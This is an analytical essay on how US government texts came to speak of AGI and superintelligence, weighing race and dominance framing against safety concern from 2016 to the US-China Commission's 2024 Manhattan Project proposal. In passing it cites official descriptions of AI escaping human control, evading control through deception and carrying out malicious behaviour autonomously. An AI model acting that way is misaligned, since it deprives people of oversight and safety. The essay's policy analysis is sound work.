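# AGI in US government language: the part played by the race with China, and what it does to concern about safety

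## What are race framing and dominance framing, and when does an official text talk about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies have named it as their goal for years. US government laws, orders and strategies long referred to "artificial intelligence", a far wider category, and officials mostly avoided the narrower term or set it aside. That began to change in the mid-2020s. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

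Competition with China is the obvious explanation for why US officials write about AGI. Testing it against the documents requires separating race framing, dominance framing and talk of AGI, which often appear together. Officials can invoke a race with China without mentioning AGI, as the 2025 AI Action Plan does. They can also write about AGI out of scientific interest or fear of accidents, without a rival in mind.

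### AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* ranks AI from systems that do a single task, to AGI, which equals a person, to superintelligence, which surpasses people in every domain.

Lawmakers do not always define superintelligence by ability alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposed ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and also AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The second part of that definition is based on danger, so a system well below human level at most things could in principle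 meet it.

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, with no claim that they are or will become general. Because the term is relative, someone has to decide which models qualify. Casar's House bill does this by computing power, generally defining an "advanced AI system" as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that a new cabinet secretary would adjust every year. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, an executive order of June 2026 has a working group that includes the National Security Agency develop a secret benchmark, which the agency will use to decide which models count. The bill's threshold measures how much computation went into a model, not how general the model is. Outsiders cannot check what the benchmark measures because it is secret.

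Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The statute describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would seem to include a spam filter.

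### Race and dominance

Race framing presents AI as a contest with a finish line and a winner, so policies are judged mainly on speed. Dominance framing presents lasting superiority over rivals as the goal, whether or not there is a finish line. The winner of a race may slow down afterward and doesn't necessarily gain lasting control. The American Moon landing of 1969, for example, settled a race without giving anyone control of the Moon. The pursuit of dominance has no set end, and a government that believes it already leads can continue it without feeling rushed.

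The order that Trump signed in January 2025 uses dominance framing without race framing. Its policy sentence, which appears in Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the United States to "sustain and enhance" its "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance". The word "sustain" implies that the United States already leads, and the sentence doesn't mention a contest, a finish line or AGI. The title of the AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) records as *Winning the Race*, uses race framing without dominance framing if read by itself, because it mentions winning but not what the winner does afterwards.

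Official texts often use race and dominance framing together. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, opens by placing America "in a race for global technology dominance", as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). Phrases like this are probably why readers treat race and dominance as one idea. Counting words will not separate them, because a passage can use the language of racing to support a goal closer to dominance. In a passage on scientific data, the Action Plan complains that other countries "have raced ahead of us", but it proposes building the largest and best datasets in the world, a pursuit with no fixed end point.

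### Framing and securitisation

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Not every frame does all four, and one sentence may do several. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which identified civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. The Action Plan uses a frame when it says that to maintain global leadership, "America’s private sector must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The problem is the possible loss of leadership, the cause is regulation, the moral judgement is the word "onerous" in the section heading,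 and the remedy is to remove the rules.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When they described it as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. Similarly, American leaders before the first Gulf War debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside that frame, so it was unlikely to influence policy. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, since readers bring frames of their own.

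Securitisation is a narrower and more drastic process. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises, an issue becomes a security issue through speech. A "securitising actor", usually someone in authority, declares that something with a claim to survival (the "referent object", often the state) faces an existential threat, and therefore claims the right to take exceptional measures outside the normal rules. This declaration is a "securitising move", and securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the measures. Terrorism, for example, kills far fewer people each year than road accidents do, but since September 2001 governments have used it to justify mass surveillance and the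 suspension of civil rights.

The theory is weakest on the audience, because nobody has settled how to tell when an audience has accepted that something is a threat, or which audience counts. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, discusses treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but objects that policies change by degrees. It also cites Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but got Parliament's formal agreement. In the American case, the corresponding audiences would be Congress, the agencies and the voters, and they may disagree.

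Writers on AI apply the word "securitisation" more or less strictly. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of US, EU and Chinese policy texts, uses it for AI's move from ordinary policy to something that requires priority, and sometimes urgent, intervention. Almost any national AI strategy would meet that standard. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) keeps closer to the Copenhagen definition. It predicts that AGI is easier to securitise than everyday commercial AI, because the threat is abstract and few people have direct experience to compare it with. But it also counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as successful securitisation, which is debatable because governments routinely restrict visas by ordinary administrative means.

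Race framing can therefore occur without securitisation. A minister who wants to win a race for export markets is not claiming that the nation's survival is at stake. Vice President JD Vance came closer to a securitising move when he warned the 2025 AI summit in Paris about "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that speech and argues that such language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. One still has to check, case by case, whether an audience then accepted exceptional measures.

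### Safety concern and security concern

Safety concern is worry that an AI system itself may do serious harm, through loss of human control, error or dangerous capabilities. Security concern is worry about what a hostile person or state may do with, to or through an AI system. The AI Action Plan expresses safety concern when it notes that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the system's behaviour hard to predict. It also expresses security concern when it tells the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications.

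The drafters wanted research on unpredictable models largely so that the armed forces could use AI more fully where lives are at stake. Sorting passages by purpose would put this one under military strength, even though the worry in it is about safety. It is therefore better to sort passages by where the harm comes from.

Labels don't reliably show which kind of danger a text is about. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme for policy texts, has one category for adversaries who exploit AI and another for harm caused by deploying AI, which is nearly the same division. But it calls the second category "Safety & Security" and includes cybersecurity measures in it, while defence against state-sponsored cyberattacks belongs to the first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control under the heading of national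 security, then treats each separately. The purpose section of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, warns that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". That phrase could cover a Chinese cyberattack or an American model that escapes its controls, and only the details of a text can show which its drafters had in mind.

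### How much an official text weighs

An official text is a statute, executive order, strategy, agency document, commission report or formal statement that a government body issues. These differ greatly in what they can commit a government to. From the heaviest to the lightest:

| Kind of text | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Bind the government and, where Congress so provides, private parties; create bodies, duties and legal definitions | Ensure that later Congresses fund it or that agencies enforce it well |
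| Executive order | Direct the executive branch, within powers that the Constitution or Congress gives the president | Amend a statute, or stop a later president from revoking it |
| Strategy | State priorities and assign tasks to agencies | Carry itself out: the tasks need orders, rules or money |
| Agency document | Show how an agency reads its task; as a formal regulation, bind outsiders | Exceed the powers that Congress gave the agency |
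| Advisory report | Put a recommendation and its reasons before Congress or the president | Oblige anyone to act on it |
| Speech or post | Announce a policy, or try one out | Create a legal duty |

The table's order is rough, since a regulation has more legal force than any strategy. The table leaves out bills because, until Congress passes them, they show only what their sponsors want. The Sanders and Casar bills, for instance, went to committee. A later president can rescind an executive order, and the Action Plan notes that Trump did this to Joe Biden's main order on AI. The plan labels its own measures "Recommended Policy Actions".

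The phrase "Super Intelligence" went through several of these ranks within weeks. Trump called for it in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. A week later he signed the order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, then posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The phrase has gone no further so far. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and has no penalty clause. It starts a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact.

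Trump's posts went further than his order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House regards anyone who still uses the old term as "THE ENEMY", but named no penalty. In a later post he claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use it or how the mandate would work. Such posts are evidence of what a president wants, but very weak evidence of what the government has bound itself to do.

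### Two questions to put to any text

Whether an official text belongs to the story of AGI and the race with China depends on whether it names AGI or superintelligence and on the reason it gives for caring.

Whether an official text talks about AGI depends on what its terms mean as well as which words it uses. "Frontier AI" and "advanced AI" do not count, because neither implies generality. "Super Intelligence" also does not count as long as it means whatever the statute calls artificial intelligence, though a new definition from Congress could change that.

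Official texts usually discuss AGI for one or more of four reasons: rivalry, danger, science and the economy. Rivalry is the fear of falling behind another state or the wish to stay ahead of it. Danger includes both safety and security concerns. A warning that China would attack with AGI if it developed it first involves both rivalry and danger, so an analyst should record both and check which one the recommendation is based on.

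One invented example is "The Department of Energy shall study how people could keep control of an artificial general intelligence." It mentions AGI but no rival, and the reason for the study is danger, specifically a safety concern. Another invented example is "America must build data centres faster than China, or Beijing will write the rules for AI." Here the reason is rivalry, in the form of a race. It doesn't mention AGI, and it would make just as much sense if AI never became general.

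A keyword search for "artificial general intelligence" would find only the first sentence, and a search for "China" would find only the second. Neither sentence supports the claim that rivalry brought AGI into government language. Some real texts resemble these examples. The Sanders and Casar bills name superintelligence and treat it as a danger, while the order of January 2025 seeks dominance and does not mention AGI in its statement of policy. To support the claim, a text has to name AGI and give rivalry as the reason, and preferably it should be a heavy one. Even such a text records only the reason the drafters chose to give, which may be the one they expected Congress or the public to accept.

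## How did official texts speak of AGI before November 2024?

The term AGI appeared in official texts before competition with China came to dominate AI policy, so that competition did not introduce it. The White House defined AGI in a public report in October 2016, eight years before the US-China Commission recommended a programme to build it. White House officials wrote the report with scientists in mind, as well as people who feared losing control of machines.

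### 2016: the White House defines AGI and sets it aside

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. President Barack Obama's science adviser and the chief technology officer signed the covering letter. The subcommittee that developed the report included the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, as well as civilian departments. Agencies did not have to follow the report's recommendations, but it expressed the administration's own view.

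The council contrasted "Narrow AI", which handles a single application such as translation, with "General AI (sometimes called Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI)". It defined General AI as a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". This definition is slightly stricter than the usual one, which allows a few exceptions. It depends on how a system behaves, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the machine really thinks.

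In 2016, officials agreed with experts in industry that AGI was at least decades away, and their covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. They were cautious because earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The officials also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That was only 24 years away, so the survey gave more reason for concern than their conclusion suggested.

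The report describes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the worst version, computers control critical systems, with "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council noted that this scenario had long been a subject of science fiction and that some industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. The concern is purely about safety, because the harm comes from the machines and no foreign state is involved.

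The council nevertheless concluded that such worries "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, which would build the capacity to handle worse problems, and should fund research on the longer term.

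That reasoning works only while no important policy depends on the answer. A limit on how large a model companies may train, for example, would be costly and makes little sense unless dangerous general systems are a real prospect. If AGI was decades away, nobody needed to decide on such a limit yet, so the argument depended largely on that forecast.

Most of the other mentions reflect scientific interest. Officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some researchers would look for a single system that could handle broader and messier tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected separate AI methods to merge into one. Still others pointed to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Leading researchers also told officials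 that there was "no clear path toward General AI".

The report contains little about rivalry with other countries. The council recommended that the government monitor AI abroad, "especially with respect to milestones", and the executive summary gives AI's strategic importance and the need for early warning as the reasons. Since some of the milestones were signs of approaching General AI, the recommendation faintly anticipates later worries about a foreign AGI. But it names no country and proposes only monitoring. In the next recommendation, the council asked American industry to keep the government informed in the same way.

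The White House science office asked for public comments in June 2016 and received 161, some of them from people worried about AI safety. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) covers the comments about safety and reproduces the council's passage on super-intelligent machines. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies how to keep such machines under control. The comments give some idea of who was raising the subject, though they don't prove why the council included the passage.

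Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the council's statement that many people compare AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that the officials knew this was too modest and wrote it to avoid alarming the public. He was guessing at motives, but the possibility matters for any reading of official texts, since a government may say little about AGI because it expects little from it or because it would rather not discuss it.

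### 2021: rivalry with China, and general AI as a research topic

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is a harder test, because China was at the centre of its work. Congress created it through a 2018 defence bill. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, and that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission could only advise, although it drafted legislative text and executive orders for others to adopt. Its members approved the final report unanimously and submitted it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

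NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". It describes a "race for AI supremacy" but says this is unlike the space race to the Moon. It considers even electricity a poor comparison, though it applies Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields" to the future of AI. A contest over something that broad has no obvious finish line, so this is dominance framing, even though it uses the vocabulary of a race.

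*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, NSCAI's overview of the technology, treats AI's lack of generality as a shortcoming for engineers to work on. The heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" appears in a list of research frontiers, alongside edge computing, teamwork between people and machines, and new ways of learning. The accompanying text observes that AI so far has shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differ fundamentally from what people can do. An endnote lists the failure to generalise among the limits of current machine learning, along with bias and opacity. The overview does not feature AGI prominently as a prize that China might take first, which one would expect if rivalry were enough to make officials write about AGI.

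The phrase "more general" is also weaker than AGI, because a system can become much more general without matching a person across nearly all tasks. It counts as half a mention of AGI at most, and the reason given for it is scientific.

The chapter was mainly about what it called "the age of deployed AI", when the technology was already in phones, routers and cars. It predicted that the next decade's research would make AI more robust, more generalisable and easier to trust. A government can fear losing a competition over this kind of AI without having a view on whether machines will ever equal people.

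### 2023: the Senate hears warnings, and the White House picks another term

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, senators began to hear about AGI from the people building it. In May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, but said his own biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs. In July the subcommittee heard the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warned about losing control of AI that matches or surpasses people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, testified with them, warning about biological weapons and asking the senators to secure the supply chain for AI chips. Rivalry therefore came up, but danger was the main reason for discussing machines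 at or above human level.

Hearings are weak evidence of a government's views. The witnesses came from companies and universities, so their testimony shows what senators were told rather than the Senate's position.

Alongside the hearings, the Senate leadership held three briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for the whole chamber on AI alone, and then nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Altman, Elon Musk and Schmidt attended the first forum. Schmidt by then chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, attended the second. Senators therefore heard arguments about both danger and rivalry in the same series of meetings.

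President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies binding instructions, on 30 October 2023, while the forums were still going on. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" but does not use the term AGI. Its term for the most powerful systems is "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large model, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performs well or could easily be made to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. These tasks include helping someone make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

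The order therefore raises the same kind of safety concern that the 2016 report attached to General AI, but ties it to what a model can do. This had a practical reason: companies had to report to the government on certain models, and they needed a test they could apply to a system they were already training. Asking whether a model matches a person at nearly everything is a poor test for that purpose, and a model could be dangerous long before it passed.

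### Early 2024: a contractor warns the State Department

In 2022, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, to study the risks of advanced AI. Its action plan, *Defense in Depth*, appeared in early 2024. The department paid for the plan but did not adopt it, and the document carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the department or the government. News reports often overstated its standing by calling it a government report.

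The Gladstone report discussed AGI by name because of the danger it could pose. Leading AI companies had declared that they intended or expected to build AGI, and the report said the results could destabilise global security as nuclear weapons once had. It distinguished weaponisation, a security concern, from loss of control, a safety concern. It treated competition as important mainly as a cause of the danger, because rivalry pushes AI companies to move quickly and neglect safeguards. But it also recommended tighter export controls on AI chips, which would help the US compete with China.

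The same authors proposed a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. The 2016 argument does not account for policies like this limit, which would be hard to justify if AGI were decades away and the fears about it unfounded. Whoever decides whether to impose it must first judge how likely the danger is.

### May 2024: senators ask for a definition

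Four senators drew that conclusion a few months later, in much milder terms. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists them as Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. As the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap based on the briefings and forums. It was meant to guide Senate committees and, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, did not propose specific legislation.

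AGI appears in two neighbouring passages of the chapter on national security, for different reasons. The first mentions it because of foreign rivals. The senators acknowledge that the intelligence agencies are monitoring technology "developed by adversaries, including artificial general intelligence (AGI)", and ask committees to consider legislation to continue this long-term monitoring. They name no country in the sentence, although elsewhere they complain that the Chinese Communist Party continues to "race ahead" on autonomous vehicles.

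In the second passage, which is about danger, the senators observe that people do not agree on what AGI means or on the threshold for declaring it achieved. They ask committees to define it with the help of experts, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to build a policy framework on the results. By contrast, the council in 2016 had held that policy should be much the same whether or not the fears were justified. The senators do not use the definition that the White House published eight years earlier.

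The senators' text is the earliest of these to name AGI and, when its passages are read together, to link it to a rival. It came out six months before the Commission's recommendation. It is a modest precedent, because the senators wanted the intelligence agencies to watch foreign AGI and committees to study the risk, but did not suggest that the United States should try to develop AGI first. Elsewhere they endorsed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, a figure they took from NSCAI, but they tied that money to research, chips and testing, without mentioning AGI.

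The senators' roadmap put AGI under national security, a heading that can cover both dangers from adversaries and dangers from the technology itself. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published a set of proposals for carrying out the roadmap, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), which begins with a chapter on AGI and the testing of advanced general-purpose systems and covers national security in a separate chapter.

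### October 2024: the security memorandum avoids the term

On 24 October 2024, less than a month before the Commission's report, Biden issued the first National Security Memorandum on AI. Like an executive order, it directs agencies to act, often by fixed deadlines. The public text of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) does not mention AGI, superintelligence or China.

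Its drafters did write about generality. They said that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", and thought one shared system might replace many separate tools across the security agencies. They defined a "frontier AI model" as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. A general-purpose model is useful for many tasks, but it can still be well below human level at most of them.

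Rivalry is the main theme. The memorandum warns that without "responsible speed" the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", who are "working hard to catch up". This is dominance framing, which presents America as ahead and needing to stay there. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum (NSM)*, likewise called it vital for national security to keep the lead in "the most advanced AI models". The White House's fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), refers to advances "at the frontier of AI". All three texts use language that would still apply if AGI never arrived.

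The memorandum also addressed safety, more concretely than the council had in 2016. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior," or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The last possibility resembles the intelligence explosion that the council had treated as a reason for "some attention," although the memorandum did not call it that.

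A classified annex covers sensitive matters, including countering adversaries' use of AI. It may mention China or AGI, so the public text shows only what the administration was willing to say openly.

### The early record side by side

| Text | Date | Names AGI? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council report | October 2016 | Yes, and defines it | Science and danger |
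| NSCAI final report, technology overview | March 2021 | In part: "more general" AI | Science |
| Senate Judiciary hearings | May and July 2023 | Yes, or equivalent terms, mostly from witnesses | Mainly danger |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | No | (Danger, attached to "dual-use foundation models") |
| Gladstone AI action plan | Early 2024 | Yes | Danger |
| Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group roadmap | May 2024 | Yes, and asks for a definition | Rivalry and danger |
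| National Security Memorandum | October 2024 | No | (Rivalry and danger, attached to "frontier" models) |

Official texts first discussed AGI as a scientific topic and a danger. Rivalry became a stated reason for naming it only in May 2024, and even then it appeared alongside danger. Competition with China therefore did not introduce AGI into official language. Rivalry was also not enough to bring the term in. Staying ahead of competitors was a high priority in both NSCAI's work and the memorandum, yet NSCAI treated general AI as a research topic, and the memorandum's public text did not mention AGI.

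The executive order and the memorandum, the two texts that could bind federal agencies, don't use the term AGI. Before November 2024 it appeared only in reports, testimony and advice, and none of these texts recommended that the United States set out to build it. Officials and their advisers proposed to watch for AGI, define it, study it or guard against it. Rivalry with China may still explain why some of them later treated it as a goal.

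## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024, and on what grounds?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, submitted on 19 November 2024, contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners singled out ten as the most important, and in the first of these they ask Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Unlike earlier official advisers, they wanted the United States to build AGI, and to build it first.

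Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how economic ties with China affect national security. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Michael Kuiken, one of the Commission's twelve members, explained that Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, whose second recommendation was to end the customs exemption for online purchases worth less than $800. Because they voted on the whole document, the result doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

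The Commission was set up by law to study China, so almost anything it recommends about AI will have rivalry as its reason, whatever its members think of the technology. That limits what the AGI recommendation can prove. The recommendation doesn't name China, though readers can easily infer the rival from the word "racing", the Commission's name and the title of the chapter behind the recommendation, "U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies". But the Commission gave Congress a goal and two instruments without stating, in the recommendation itself, what China was doing that made them necessary.

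### A definition with two thresholds

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is stricter than the first and close to superintelligence. A system that did every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional would meet only the first, because the best mathematicians and lawyers would still outperform it.

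The gap matters because the Commission proposed a race, and the choice of standard determines when that race is over. Under the first standard, the programme could end successfully with systems still roughly at human level, while the second would require it to continue well past that point, into the range where the worries about losing control are most serious. The White House's 2016 definition avoided this problem by setting only the lower standard.

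The wording also varies between copies. *Recommendations*, a list on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website, says AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, and MeriTalk quoted the same verb in its report on the release. The intended word was presumably "surpass." The error doesn't change the policy, but it suggests that nobody read the key sentence very closely.

The recommendation combines race framing with dominance framing. "Racing to and acquiring" describes a contest that ends when someone acquires AGI. The passage on contracts refers instead to "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", which a government would have to keep defending after it had built the first system.

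### The two instruments: contracts and a DX rating

The first instrument is multiyear contracts. Congress normally provides funds a year at a time, and agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet provided. A company is unlikely to build a data centre for a government customer whose funding might end the next autumn. The Commission therefore asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". It named no sum, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out. Kuiken later told Axios that the Commission had largely left the design of the contracts to the executive branch.

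The second instrument would move AI projects up their suppliers' queues. The Commission asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The system rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law from the Korean War, and the Commerce Department writes its rules. It works in five steps:

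1. The Defense Department gives a programme a rating. Most military programmes get DO, the ordinary rating. DX is for those of the highest national urgency, and only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve it.
2. The buyer marks the order with the rating and a firm delivery date.
3. The supplier normally has to accept the order. It may refuse on limited grounds, for example if the buyer won't pay its regular price.
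4. If the supplier can't otherwise meet the date, it rearranges its schedule. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before orders with no rating.
5. The supplier passes the rating on when it buys the parts it needs, so the same priority applies all the way down the supply chain.

Suppose a factory can build ten large electrical transformers a month. It has promised January's ten to a power company, whose order has no rating, and February's ten to a naval shipyard, whose order has a DO rating. Then a DX order arrives for an AI data centre that needs twenty by the end of February.

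| Month | Schedule before the DX order | Schedule after it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Power company (no rating) | AI data centre (DX) |
| February | Naval shipyard (DO) | AI data centre (DX) |
| March | Free | Naval shipyard (DO) |
| April | Free | Power company (no rating) |

The shipyard gets its transformers a month late and the power company three months late. Neither can successfully sue the factory for the delay, because the law protects suppliers who comply with a rated order. If the data centre had needed its twenty transformers only by the end of April, the factory would have used its free months and nobody would have waited. A DX rating therefore guarantees a delivery date, by delaying other customers' orders if necessary, and in itself costs the Treasury little.

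The rating works because few programmes have it. In 2007, for instance, the Pentagon gave it to the mine-resistant vehicles that troops needed in Iraq. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a much larger category that could include chips, cooling equipment, transformers and gas turbines. If all of these had the top rating, AI companies' orders would mostly compete with one another, and the rules would rank them by delivery date. They would also take priority over much of the Pentagon's ordinary buying. The recommendation doesn't limit the category or address whose orders would be delayed.

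### Who was behind it

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea. He argued that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", so the United States had to be the first mover. He had previously been national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, whose working group mentioned AGI in its May 2024 roadmap, though that doesn't establish that the roadmap influenced the Commission's recommendation.

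Commissioner Jacob Helberg spoke for the proposal on the day of its release. At the time he advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans should take this extremely seriously. Digital Watch's summary of his remarks changed this claim about China's intentions into one about its "rapid advancements in AGI". Nobody had built AGI at the time.

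Some coverage also exaggerated the proposal's standing. The Decoder attributed it to Congress in the headline *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but Congress had only received it.

### Was there evidence that China was racing to AGI?

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence threadbare. He found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommend an American race to build it. He concluded that nothing in the report supported what Helberg had told Reuters. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

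The report's description of China's aims fits Lovely's reading. In their introduction, the commissioners wrote that Beijing wants self-sufficiency and global dominance in key sectors, and listed AI alongside computer chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. A government can want to dominate the AI industry, as it wants to dominate the battery industry, without trying to build a machine that equals people at everything. The commissioners also described the two countries as "neck and neck", a phrase The Decoder quotes, but they were writing about emerging technologies in general and added that the leader varies from one to another. One of the Commission's six hearings that year dealt with current and emerging technologies. Going by their titles, the other five dealt with consumer products, China's military, the Middle East, economic strategy and stockpiling.

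Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These mistakes suggest haste and reduce confidence in the Commission's judgement of a technical subject, but they aren't evidence about whether China was racing.

His own evidence on Chinese intentions was uneven. He relied partly on a national AI plan from 2017, which predated the systems that made AGI seem near. He accepted that governments' public statements are an uncertain guide to what they intend. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reached a similar view from more recent material, finding that Washington sometimes frames the subject as a "race to AGI", while discussion in Beijing centres on economic and industrial uses.

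The Commission may have known more than it published, since it received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. But the briefing topics it mentioned in its letter to Congress, such as Hong Kong's security law, Taiwan's new government and Chinese overhead surveillance, did not include AI. Kuiken's account also makes secret proof less likely, because he argued that the United States should act without waiting for proof.

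### The case for acting without proof

Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. He did not think they could count on the intelligence agencies to find out in time if China was further ahead than expected. The reasoning is like that for buying insurance. If coming second would be disastrous, even a small chance of it justifies a large expense, and a government that waits until it is certain may act too late.

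In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which surprised many people in Washington. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that Chinese companies could catch up quickly, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state had set out to build AGI.

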